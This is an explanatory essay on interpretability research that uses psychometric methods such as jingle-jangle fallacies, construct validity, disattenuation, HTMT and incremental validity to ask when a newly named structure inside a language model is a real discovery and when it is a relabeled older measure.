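# How to tell a new interpretability construct from a relabeled old measure

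## What would make a named structure inside a model new?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A network produces thousands of numbers for every word it processes, and researchers search those numbers for parts and patterns that explain the network's behaviour. They usually name what they find, and the literature now includes features, heads, circuits and spaces. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, added the "J-space", a set of internal states built from directions tied to words the model might go on to say.

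A newly named structure inside a model may be a discovery, or it may be a new word for something researchers could already compute by older and simpler means. Psychologists have had the same problem with names for human traits for more than a century, and their tests for it carry over fairly well to neural networks. Applying those tests requires some knowledge of how a language model works and of the simple measures that a new construct has to outperform.

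### Layers, the residual stream and the unembedding matrix

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In each layer, an attention block made up of units called heads brings in information from earlier positions in the text. A feed-forward block made up of units called neurons then works on each position separately. Researchers call the numbers at any point in this process activations.

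A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it on:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l. The running total is the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as a shared communication channel. Every head and every feed-forward block reads from it and adds its output back. Because these outputs are summed, a head in layer 3 can affect layer 30 without the layers in between relaying its output.

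After the last layer, the model turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into a prediction. It rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called LayerNorm, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

### Three measures that a new one has to beat

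In 2020 nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post, pointed out that nothing confines this last step to the last layer. The vector has the same width all the way through, so one can apply the step anywhere:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(hₗ))

This method, the logit lens, gives a ranked list of words for every layer and position. In GPT-2, the lists made sense well before the final layer. At a point where the text continued "aut" with "oregressive", the top-ranked continuation at an earlier layer was "oreceptor". The method works because each layer tends to make a small change to a running total, which keeps the layers in roughly the same coordinates. A model that rotated its vectors at every layer could perform the same computation, but the lens would return gibberish.

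*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) writes the final vector as hₗ plus the sum of everything the later layers add. The logit lens keeps hₗ and drops the sum, so it shows the prediction the model would make if processing stopped there, but not everything the model has stored. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the passage, yet at the position of the prediction the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, adds that a word ranked first at layer 10 may be gone by the end, because later layers can overwrite it.

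Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave implausible readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly available models. They also found that even where it seemed to work, drift in the coordinates from layer to layer made its output hard to interpret. Their "tuned lens" fits a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, from which Anthropic derived the J-space, is a later fix for the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present it as a refinement of the logit lens.

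A researcher can use a linear probe to look for things that no single word expresses, but this requires labeled examples. The researcher collects activations from, for example, a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and returns "true" when the total is above zero. Probes often recover information that the model's answers don't reveal. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on statements with and without negation in six families of openly available models. The probes told true from false at or near the best possible score in every family, but several of the models without assistant training answered badly when asked about the same negated statements.

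If a probe can find information that a model's answer does not reflect, the probe's success does not prove that the model uses that information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recall an example in *Position*, a paper on causality and interpretability claims. A linear probe on the activations of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, identifies parts of speech with over 97 percent accuracy. But probes of similar capacity also did well on random labels, and when other researchers removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT predicted words about as well as before.

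The third baseline is the activation norm, the length of the vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It takes no labels and no training, and it may seem too crude to bother with. The reason to bother is that the score of an activation h along any direction w factors into three parts:

w·h = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The score can double because the activation has turned towards the direction, or merely because the activation has become twice as long. A structure that "lights up" on certain tokens may therefore record nothing except that activations are long there. The logit lens will not expose this, since LayerNorm divides the length out before the scoring starts. Someone has to compute the norm and compare.

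These procedures only read activations, but researchers also edit activations during a run and observe how the output changes. Ablation removes a direction v from an activation, usually by subtracting the activation's component along v. Steering adds a multiple of v. A swap exchanges one direction for another. Gurnee and colleagues do this by measuring how far an activation extends along the vectors for two words, exchanging the two amounts, and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Such an edit can establish that a direction affects behaviour, but it can't by itself establish that the direction deserves its own name. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is because several distinct features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

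### Constructs, measures and their names

A logit-lens reading, a probe's score and a norm are all measures, meaning procedures that turn activations into a score. "Uncertainty", "honesty" and "workspace" are constructs, which are properties that researchers infer from measures because they can't observe them directly. The distinction comes from the social sciences. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things like income. They need to state and test the assumptions behind that inference.

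Temperature makes the relation exact. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) treats it as a construct, the average kinetic energy of a substance's molecules, and writes the reading of a thermometer as

x₁ = w₁τ + ε₁

where τ is the temperature, w₁ sets the thermometer's scale and ε₁ is its error. A second thermometer has its own w₂ and ε₂. One in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit will hardly ever show the same number, and there is still only one temperature. So a difference between two readings is no sign, as it stands, of a difference between two constructs.

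Names can mislead in two ways. The jangle fallacy is to assume that two things are different because they have different names, as when someone thinks paracetamol and acetaminophen are different drugs. The jingle fallacy is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. The blog post *Naming measurement instruments* gives the example of a shopper who mistakes almond milk for milk. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, show both fallacies in personality questionnaires. The statement "I finish whatever I begin" can be used to measure "grit" or "conscientiousness", while the label "orderliness" covers both "I can never find anything" and "I do unexpected things".

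The two terms are easy to mix up. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a review of studies that measure social attitudes from text, uses "jangle fallacy" for a case where two papers both report "bias" but may be measuring different things, which is a jingle fallacy by the usual definitions. The review also found that, of the 17 papers it coded, 10 defined their construct fully and the rest did so in part, but none fully showed that its measure was distinct from measures of other things.

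Psychologists have worried more about jangle than about jingle. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, puts this down to convenience: standard statistics can detect two scales that duplicate each other, whereas a shared label that hides two meanings leaves no such trace in the data. Interpretability has reason to worry about both, because its most common word is already ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues list four different objects that papers call a "feature":

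- a single neuron;
- a direction in activation space, along which activations vary with some property of interest;
- an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list;
- a node in a circuit, meaning a part of the subnetwork that produces a given behaviour.

They themselves use a fifth definition, under which a feature is any subspace of the activations. The meanings also overlap, since a circuit's nodes may be whole attention heads in one paper and single neurons or dictionary entries in another. So when two papers each report "a feature for deception", one may be describing a neuron and the other a direction that has little to do with it. A reader who treats both as evidence about the same thing commits the jingle fallacy. It is just as easy to mistake one object for two because it has two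 names, which can happen when one team's direction and another team's dictionary entry point the same way.

Readers can agree on which object a paper describes and still disagree about how much the paper claims about it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes six levels of claim. The lowest is that a decoder with access to the activation predicts the feature better than a predictor without that access. The highest is that the account correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods support. They blame the field's young vocabulary more than its findings. A typical example is "encodes", which some readers take to mean that a probe can recover the feature and others take to mean that the model uses the feature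 in its computation.

### Three verdicts on one finding

Suppose a team collects prompts on which a model hedges ("perhaps", "I'm not certain") and prompts on which it answers flatly. Using a common method, the team averages the activations at layer 20 for each group, subtracts one average from the other, and names the result the "hesitation direction". On new prompts, the score along this direction rises before hedged answers, and steering along it makes the model hedge more.

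Then a colleague computes an old measure, the entropy of the model's output, −Σ p log p. Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Across ten thousand prompts, hesitation and entropy correlate at 0.9.

A correlation of 0.9 means that the two scores share 0.9², or 81 percent, of their variance. Whether the hesitation direction is redundant depends on what the other 19 percent consists of.

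The part of the hesitation score that entropy does not account for may be noise. If it does not recur when the team rewords the prompts and measures again, and does not help predict which answers are wrong once entropy is known, then the hesitation direction is a **relabeled measure**, a more evocative name for output uncertainty.

Entropy may instead be the flawed measure. When asked for the capital of France, a model can divide its probability between "Paris", "The" and "It", which are three ways to begin the same correct answer. This raises entropy even though the uncertainty is about wording, not the city. If the hesitation score stays low in such cases and identifies wrong answers more reliably than entropy does, the direction is a **better measure of a known thing**. That is a useful improvement, but the team has not discovered a new property of the model.

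A structure is new only if its score and the old measure sometimes diverge in a way that neither noise nor poor measurement explains. Suppose that on some questions about drug doses, the model puts 99 percent of its probability on one answer, so entropy is low, but the hesitation score is high. On these questions, a high hesitation score predicts that the model will withdraw its answer when the user asks "are you sure?", and entropy does not. Ablating the hesitation direction stops the withdrawals without changing entropy, while steering along a different direction raises entropy without affecting the withdrawals. In that case, the model contains two things that happen to rise and fall together on ordinary prompts. We would still need to check whether "hesitation" is a good name for the new one.

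The team's original evidence, the rising score and the successful steering, is the same in all three versions of the story, so no number of added prompts can show which version is true. Only a comparison with entropy can, and the team could publish without making one.

The jangle fallacy, treating one measure as two because it has two names, also distorts later work, because people count the same evidence twice. Suppose an auditor puts the odds that an answer is unreliable at 1 to 20. A high entropy reading is five times as likely for an unreliable answer as for a reliable one, and so is a high hesitation reading. If both readings are high and the two measures are independent, the auditor multiplies the odds by 25 to get 25 to 20, a probability of about 56 percent. If hesitation is entropy relabeled, the second reading adds no information, so the odds are 5 to 20, a probability of 20 percent.

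Methods can duplicate each other in the same way. Laubrock used several techniques to locate the effects of assistant training in a network. Stitching joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, and patching copies internal states from one version into the other at chosen positions. Laubrock points out that a plain stitch at a given layer is equivalent to patching the whole residual stream there at every position, so the two techniques are "two views of one family of interventions". Laubrock also says that steering at the position where the model answers adds no independent test, because it largely restates the difference already visible in the answers.

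## How does psychology catch old constructs under new names?

Psychologists have warned about misleading names since the early days of mental testing. They usually credit the jingle fallacy to Thorndike's *An introduction to the theory of mental and social measurements* (1904) and the jangle fallacy to Truman Kelley, who described it in 1927. Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement", which schools tested separately although the tests largely measured the same thing.

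In the same year, the physicist Percy Bridgman published an account of scientific concepts that rules out the jangle fallacy. He held that a concept is the set of operations used to measure it, so two sets of operations strictly need two names. On this view, a mercury thermometer and an infrared thermometer measure different things by definition. Psychologists needed a different account of what a trait is to argue that two tests measured the same trait, or that a new test measured a new trait.

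### The web of laws around a construct

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that was working out what evidence a test needs before publication. For some tests the answer is easy. An employer who uses a block-building test to predict job performance can check whether scores correlate with performance, and doesn't need to know what else the test measures. But there is no standard measure of anxiety to check a test against, so no single correlation can show that a test measures it.

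To check whether a test measures anxiety, a researcher can state the laws that anxiety should obey and see whether the scores obey them. In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, which fits both anxiety and academic ambition. Further results favor anxiety. The test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which should correlate with ambition.

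Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connect constructs to things we can observe and to each other. In their account, adding a new construct to the network is justified if it generates new predictions that observation confirms, or if it allows fewer laws to predict the same observations. Two procedures count as measures of the same thing if their places in the network tie them to the same construct. That is why physicists can speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, though they measure the two in entirely different ways.

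The "psychopathic deviate" scale, part of a long personality questionnaire called the MMPI, is a real case of a useful construct. Its makers built it from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, among professional actors, and among school pupils whom their classmates judged least responsible. It is hard to write a description of behaviour that covers all these groups. Yet clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed each result, so the construct allowed some predictions that a list of known high scorers would not.

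Cronbach and Meehl also set a strict standard for redundancy, allowing one test to replace another only if neither has more than negligible reliable variance (variance that is not noise) of its own.

Trochim points out in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the network came without a practical method for applying it. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed the advice to quantify their networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

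### A matrix of two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, offered a check that needs only a table of correlations. They start from the fact that every score mixes a trait with a method. A person's score on an honesty questionnaire depends partly on honesty, and partly on how readily the person agrees with statements and how much they want to look good. The same tendencies affect scores on a courtesy questionnaire, so the two scores will correlate even if honesty and courtesy are unrelated. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

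One of their examples uses tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each in a verbal and a pictorial version. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the correlations in bold are between two measures of the same trait.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | .63 | (.71) | | |
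| Mechanical, pictorial | **.61** | .45 | (.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | .49 | **.51** | .64 | (.67) |

The bold values are well above zero, as convergent validity requires. Campbell and Fiske's other requirements all concern discriminant validity. Each bold value should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, here .49 and .45. Both do, although the value for the electrical tests exceeds .49 by only .02.

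Each bold value should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured in the same way, here .63 and .64, but neither does. Someone's score on the verbal mechanical test predicts their verbal electrical score slightly better than it predicts their pictorial mechanical score, so the format of the questions matters at least as much as their subject. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. That requirement doesn't help here, because two traits have only one relation between them, but it becomes useful with three or more.

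The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that about 61 percent of the systematic variance in these tests came from a general factor shared by all four, and only about 11 percent from the difference between electrical and mechanical content. Campbell and Fiske don't think anyone can say what the general factor is. It may be workshop experience, which teaches both subjects, or skill at multiple-choice tests.

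A correlation can easily mislead when read apart from the rest of such a table. One study measured 57 people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses, both by interview and with a checklist of descriptive traits. The two attitudes correlated .64 when interviewers assessed both, but attitude to the boss by interview correlated −.10 with attitude to the boss by checklist. The .64 is therefore weaker evidence for a general attitude to authority than it seems alone. In another study, of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated .46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but also .46 with an objective measure of effort.

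"Social intelligence" is the classic case of a construct that tests failed to distinguish from general ability. In 1936 Robert Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of ordinary mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske later rearranged six of the subtests into a matrix. The social subtests, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states, correlated .28 with each other on average, and .33 with mental-alertness subtests of a different type. So a score on one social subtest, if anything, predicted the other social scores less well than it predicted general ability.

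Campbell and Fiske then relabeled the same correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity. Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the researcher set out to measure.

Discrimination is harder to show than convergence. Agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show convergence, but showing discrimination fully would require comparing a measure with every other trait, which nobody can do. The choice of comparisons therefore matters. In their example, social poise is easy to tell apart from aesthetic interests, so that comparison proves little. A researcher should also tell it apart from leadership, the more similar trait.

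### Correcting for noise

The reliabilities in the table matter because noise lowers correlations, even between two measures of the same thing. One trait with two names can therefore look like two traits because the questionnaires are unreliable.

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to undo this. Write each observed score as a true score plus an error. The reliability of a measure, r_XX, is the share of its variance that comes from the true score, so the true scores' standard deviation is √r_XX times that of the observed scores. If the errors are random and independent, they add nothing to the covariance of the two measures and only inflate the standard deviations by which we divide it. The correlation between the true scores is then

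r_true = r_XY / √(r_XX × r_YY)

The hesitation direction from the earlier invented example correlated .9 with entropy. If each score has a reliability of .9, the corrected correlation is .9/√(.9 × .9), or 1, so the 19 percent of variance they did not share was all noise. If each has a reliability of .99, the corrected correlation is .91, and about 17 percent of the true variance remains unshared.

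In the matrix above, the correction raises the bold values from .61 and .51 to .71 and .74. The correlations with neither trait nor method in common rise to .63 and .59. Noise had therefore shrunk the electrical tests' lead from about .11 to .02. These tests still fail the other comparison, because the correction also raises the same-format correlations, to .79 and .86.

The formula can also overcorrect when errors are not independent, for example when a respondent fills in both questionnaires in the same bad mood. A reliability estimate that is too low also makes the corrected correlation too high, sometimes above 1. Marsh and colleagues (2026) have extended Campbell and Fiske's framework to use latent correlations, which are a statistical model's estimates of the correlations between the underlying traits rather than the noisy scores.

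### Where should one draw the line?

Campbell and Fiske thought it was too early for summary statistics and wanted researchers to study the whole matrix. Later researchers mostly preferred a rule, and the blog post *Discriminant Validity in Practice* describes the three in common use. All three developed from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many questionnaire items by a few unobserved variables, called factors. An item's loading is its correlation with its factor.

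Claes Fornell and David Larcker proposed the oldest of these rules in 1981. It uses the average variance extracted (AVE), which is the mean of the squared loadings of a construct's items. The AVE measures the share of the items' variance that the construct explains. Its square root should be larger than the construct's correlation with any other construct, meaning that the construct has more in common with its own items than with other constructs.

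But the result depends on the quality of the items as well as on how similar the constructs are. Two constructs that correlate at .80 fail if every item loads at .70, because the square root of the AVE is then .70, but they pass if every item loads at .90.

In 2015 Jörg Henseler, Christian Ringle and Marko Sarstedt introduced the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares correlations across constructs with correlations within them:

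HTMT = mean r between A's items and B's items / √(mean r among A's items × mean r among B's items)

The heterotrait-monotrait (HTMT) ratio estimates how strongly two constructs would correlate without measurement error. A value near 1 suggests that they are one construct. Henseler and colleagues proposed an upper limit of .85, or .90 for constructs that are close in meaning.

The result for the mechanical and electrical tests depends heavily on the choice of items. The four correlations across the two subjects average .55, and the correlations within the subjects are .61 and .51, so the ratio is .55/√(.61 × .51), or .99. By this measure, mechanical and electrical knowledge are indistinguishable. But two of the four cross-subject correlations are between tests in the same format. Without those two, the ratio drops to .84, just inside the stricter limit. A shared format can therefore inflate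 the modern statistic, just as Campbell and Fiske warned it could inflate the correlations in the raw table.

The most direct approach is to compare two factor models, one that lets the constructs correlate freely and one that fixes their correlation at 1, which makes them a single factor. If the second model fits significantly worse, the data favour two constructs. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) used this approach to check whether older and newer tests of "attention control" measure the same ability or only share a name, which would be a jingle fallacy. It found that the two groups of tests overlapped but were not interchangeable. Two factors fit better than one, with a chi-square difference of 15.18 for one extra parameter, where 3.84 would be significant at the 5 percent level. When participants took the tests again, the difference was 40.35.

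But this test asks whether the correlation is exactly 1, and a large enough sample will reject that even if the true figure is .98. In a 2022 guideline, Mikko Rönkkö and Eunseong Cho treat discriminant validity as a matter of degree and look at the upper end of the confidence interval around the estimated correlation between the factors. If it is below .8, they see no problem. From .8 to .9 they see a marginal problem, from .9 to 1 a moderate one, and at 1 or above a severe one. These bands are conventions too, but a researcher who uses them can't report a correlation of .98 as a successful demonstration of two constructs.

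Cronbach and Meehl had asked how much of a test's variance belonged to the construct, instead of setting a pass mark. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 36 percent (.60²). The estimated share is therefore between 36 and 84 percent, a wide range that further studies can narrow.

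### Grit and conscientiousness

The best-known recent dispute over a renamed trait concerns grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Her questionnaire measures two facets, perseverance of effort and consistency of interest. Personality psychologists already had a trait called conscientiousness, one of the "Big Five" dimensions, that covers self-control and goal-directed behaviour. The dispute mattered in practice because American schools were designing lessons to teach grit as a skill, while psychologists regard conscientiousness as a trait that direct teaching may not change.

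*Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) combined 584 results from 88 independent samples totaling 66,807 people. *Discriminant Validity in Practice* gives the resulting correlation between grit and conscientiousness as about .66 before correction for measurement error and .84 after it. That increase implies reliabilities of around .79 for both questionnaires. The two traits look merely related before the correction, when they share 44 percent of their variance, but the correction raises that share to 71 percent.

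A correlation of .84 is good reason to suspect that the two constructs are the same, but it can't settle the matter alone. According to the blog post, they are difficult to defend as separate constructs. The correlation is just below the HTMT limit of .85, though Rönkkö and Cho's bands would make it at least a marginal problem. It also depends heavily on the reliabilities used to correct it. If both were .70, the corrected correlation would be .94, and if both were .90, it would be .73.

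A new measure should also improve prediction. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest proposed that a new test should show incremental validity, which means it should improve on predictions made from information that is easier to get. Grit's correlation with academic success is weak to begin with. NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016) reports that the meta-analysis found a correlation of .18, about 3 percent of the variance. Duckworth's own 2007 figure was .20. For comparison, the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlates about .50 with performance in college.

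A better-known number had made grit look far more powerful. In 2009 Duckworth and Patrick Quinn reported that West Point cadets who scored one standard deviation above average on grit were "99% more likely" to complete summer training. The 99 percent was the increase in their odds of finishing. About 95 percent of all cadets finish, which is odds of 19 to 1. Doubling those odds to 38 to 1 raises the chance of finishing to about 97 percent. Duckworth accepted the criticism of the wording and pointed out that the paper's tables were correct.

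The meta-analysis did find some support for grit's perseverance facet, which predicted performance considerably better than consistency of interest did and explained some variance in academic performance even after Credé and colleagues controlled for conscientiousness (though a noisy measure of conscientiousness can produce part of such a gain by itself). According to Iowa State University (2016), Credé's employer, perseverance also predicted high school grades better than the full grit score did. Including consistency of interest evidently weakened the prediction. This counts against grit as Duckworth defined it, because passion for a long-term goal was supposed to distinguish grit from ordinary diligence.

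Duckworth replied that she would rather think of grit as "a member of the conscientiousness family", with predictive power of its own. Some later work supports her. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* isolated the part of grit that conscientiousness did not account for, and found that it was still associated with income and working overtime. For income and other signs of career success, its effects matched or exceeded those of conscientiousness. But it hardly predicted career engagement, even though grit is supposed to be about striving towards long-term goals.

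Comparing perseverance with conscientiousness as a whole may also be too easy a test. Conscientiousness includes tidiness, which has little to do with exam results, so a narrow scale about hard work could predict them better than the whole trait does without measuring anything new. A harder test compares perseverance with the facet of conscientiousness closest to it. *New wine in an old bottle* makes this comparison, and calls earlier evidence that grit adds to conscientiousness "at best mixed".

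On this evidence, the overall grit score can fairly be called a relabeled measure. Perseverance looks more like a better measure of a known construct, because it measures the part of conscientiousness that matters most for school and work.

### How many duplicates are there?

Grit attracted attention because it was famous, but organisational psychologists suspect that old constructs are routinely given new names. In 2010, Le and colleagues found that two staples of the field, job satisfaction and commitment to one's employer, were nearly indistinguishable after correction for measurement error. In 2016, Shaffer, DeGeest and Li published a guide to checking related constructs for overlap, aiming to slow the growth in their number. Such studies take a lot of work because the same people have to answer both questionnaires, and with hundreds of scales there are too many pairs to check one by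 one.

An easier way is to compare the scales' wording. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) took 4,452 items from 459 scales in a public collection of personality questionnaires. They used a language model to turn each item and each scale label into a vector, then averaged the item vectors in each scale to represent its content. They then looked for pairs of scales that were much closer in content than in label, or much closer in label than in content.

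Wulff and Mata found 164 candidate jangles (similar scales with different names) and 340 candidate jingles (different scales with the same or similar names). In one jangle, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale from different questionnaires had seven items in common, among them "follow a schedule". Shared items don't explain every candidate jangle, because seven had none. Most of the jingles involved near-synonyms rather than identical labels. For example, of two scales called "friendliness" and "amiability", one had items about bad moods and the other had items about warming up quickly to people. When Wulff and Mata regrouped the scales by content, they replaced the original 277 labels with 68 and had fewer than half as many mismatches.

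The counts depend on the threshold for "similar". Wulff and Mata derived their threshold by assuming that the collection contains between 5 and 100 real constructs, and they call the choice arbitrary. They report that the balance between jingles and jangles is more stable than the totals.

Similar wording may not mean a similar trait. For scales that the model had not seen in training, its predictions correlated .63 with the correlations in people's actual answers. That is impressive for a method that doesn't collect any answers to those scales, but it leaves about 60 percent of the variation unexplained. People's answers may not be an independent check either. *What are we really measuring* (2026) argues that wording can shape the results of factor analysis independently of psychology, because items may group together or separate depending on whether they share vocabulary. If so, a language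 model and a factor analysis could agree that two measures are duplicates just because their wording is similar. Wulff and Mata's list is best used to decide which pairs deserve a proper study with behavioural measures.

### Sibling constructs

Some researchers think psychology should keep certain overlapping constructs separate. Hartman argues that people preoccupied with redundancy see real conceptual differences as needless proliferation. In 2021, Katherine Lawson and Richard Robins proposed a middle category, "sibling constructs", which are closely related but not identical and can both be worth keeping. As a physical example, a child's height and weight rise together, but a doctor records both because a child whose weight stops keeping up with height may be ill.

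Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, lists Lawson and Robins' ten criteria for comparing two constructs. They include how strongly the measures correlate, whether their items form one factor or two, and whether each measure predicts something beyond the other. Other criteria are whether the traits develop along the same path, whether they share a cause, whether one causes the other, and whether one is a temporary state and the other its lasting version. Two constructs can look alike on some criteria and different on others, so the outcome is a judgement about how similar they are.

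The remaining criteria compare the constructs' definitions and their nomological networks, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl. To quantify how similar the networks are, the researcher correlates each measure with the same set of outside variables and calculates how well the two lists of correlations agree. An ordinary correlation between the lists would miss differences in size. Suppose one measure correlates .10, .20 and .30 with three outcomes and the other .30, .40 and .50. The lists correlate perfectly, although the second measure predicts all three outcomes much better. Lawson and Robins therefore enter every pair twice, once in each order, which penalises differences in size. For these lists, the agreement falls from 1 to −.20.

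Researchers disagree about the cutoff here too. Lawson and Robins suggested treating networks as equivalent from .60 upwards, while other studies have used about .90. Blötner thinks .60 is too easy to reach because questionnaires filled in by the same people tend to agree anyway. He proposes setting the cutoff for each case at 1 minus the fraction of outside variables on which the two measures clearly differ. If they clearly differ on 5 out of 20 variables, the cutoff would be .75.

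Oddly, this rule makes it easier to declare the measures the same the more often they differ, because the cutoff falls as the differences increase. If they differed on 15 of the 20 variables, an agreement of only .30 would count as redundancy. Blötner warns that extreme cutoffs should make researchers doubt their choice of variables, but the rule depends heavily on researchers following that warning.

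His other proposal is more useful. Before collecting data, researchers should say which outcomes the two constructs should predict to different degrees, and how large the differences should be. Blötner and Andreas Mokros did this for sadism and the milder, non-clinical form of psychopathy. By definition, sadism has more to do with aggression and the desire to dominate, so a sadism scale should correlate with both more strongly than a psychopathy scale does. The correlations were similar, and later studies confirmed this.

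A study that finds no difference between two measures is informative only if it could have detected one. Blötner calculates that when two measures correlate .40 with each other, 500 participants are too few to detect a gap between correlations of .10 and .20 with a third variable, and 950 are enough. With 4,000 participants and measures that correlate .80, even a gap between .10 and .12 is statistically significant, though hardly anyone would keep two constructs for so small a difference. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. That depends partly on whether it would be worse to merge two real traits and lose useful work, or to keep one trait under two names and duplicate research.

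## Does the new measure predict anything the old ones do not?

Sechrest wanted a new psychological test to improve on predictions made from information that was easier to get. Almost the same requirement applies to language models, with prompts in place of people. The easier information is anything a researcher can get without the new construct, such as the model's output probabilities, the logit lens, the activation norm, or the text of the prompt.

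The researcher first fixes an outcome, for example whether the model's answer turns out to be wrong, and sets some of the prompts aside. On the remaining prompts she fits the best predictor of the outcome that she can build from the old measures. She then fits a second predictor from the same measures plus the new one, and scores both on the prompts she set aside. If the outcome is a number, the usual score is R², the share of its variance that the predictor explains, and the gain is

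ΔR² = R²(old + new) − R²(old)

The held-out prompts are essential because an extra predictor, even one made of random numbers, will nearly always raise R² a little on the data used for fitting.

The combined predictor is needed because the two measures' separate scores don't show how much they overlap. If the old measure explains 35 percent of the variance and the new one explains 30, together they could explain 35 percent if the new measure adds nothing, or 65 percent if they don't overlap at all. *LLM Microscope* (2025) found that classifiers trained on raw activations (hidden states) predicted whether an answer was correct nearly as well as classifiers trained on logit-lens features. So the logit lens isn't necessary for predicting correctness, but the two kinds of classifier might still catch different errors.

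### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) develops the combined test for probes. It describes a hypothetical representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such ambiguity is fairly rare, so a probe given only the word does well, and a probe on this representation does worse. The usual practice was to subtract the word-only score from the representation's score, which would give a negative result even though the representation contains exactly the information the word lacks.

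Their alternative gives the baseline to both probes:

gain = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here X is the text, φ(X) the representation under study and B the baseline. The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros hold the place of the missing representation. If performance is the average log-probability that the probe gives to the correct label, the gain becomes an amount of information:

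I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

H_V is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains for the best predictor in a chosen family V, such as all linear classifiers. The restriction to a family is necessary because, in Shannon's unrestricted sense, activations computed from a text cannot contain more information about Y than the text does. Similarly, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but a linear classifier can use only the decrypted version.

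Hewitt and colleagues tried this on ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors. The information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second when measured by subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured by the conditional method. About half of the apparent loss was information about the word's identity, which the baseline already had.

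A gain also needs a scale, because the data may not have allowed a larger one. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score between a floor, which is what some simple description of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. He calls the distance between them headroom and reports the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (R²(probe) − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

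In one experiment, small transformers were trained to combine the results of simulated studies and then given a different kind of data. The conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share of the headroom recovered stayed at about 95 percent. Without the headroom figures, the drop in gain would look like a representation breaking down.

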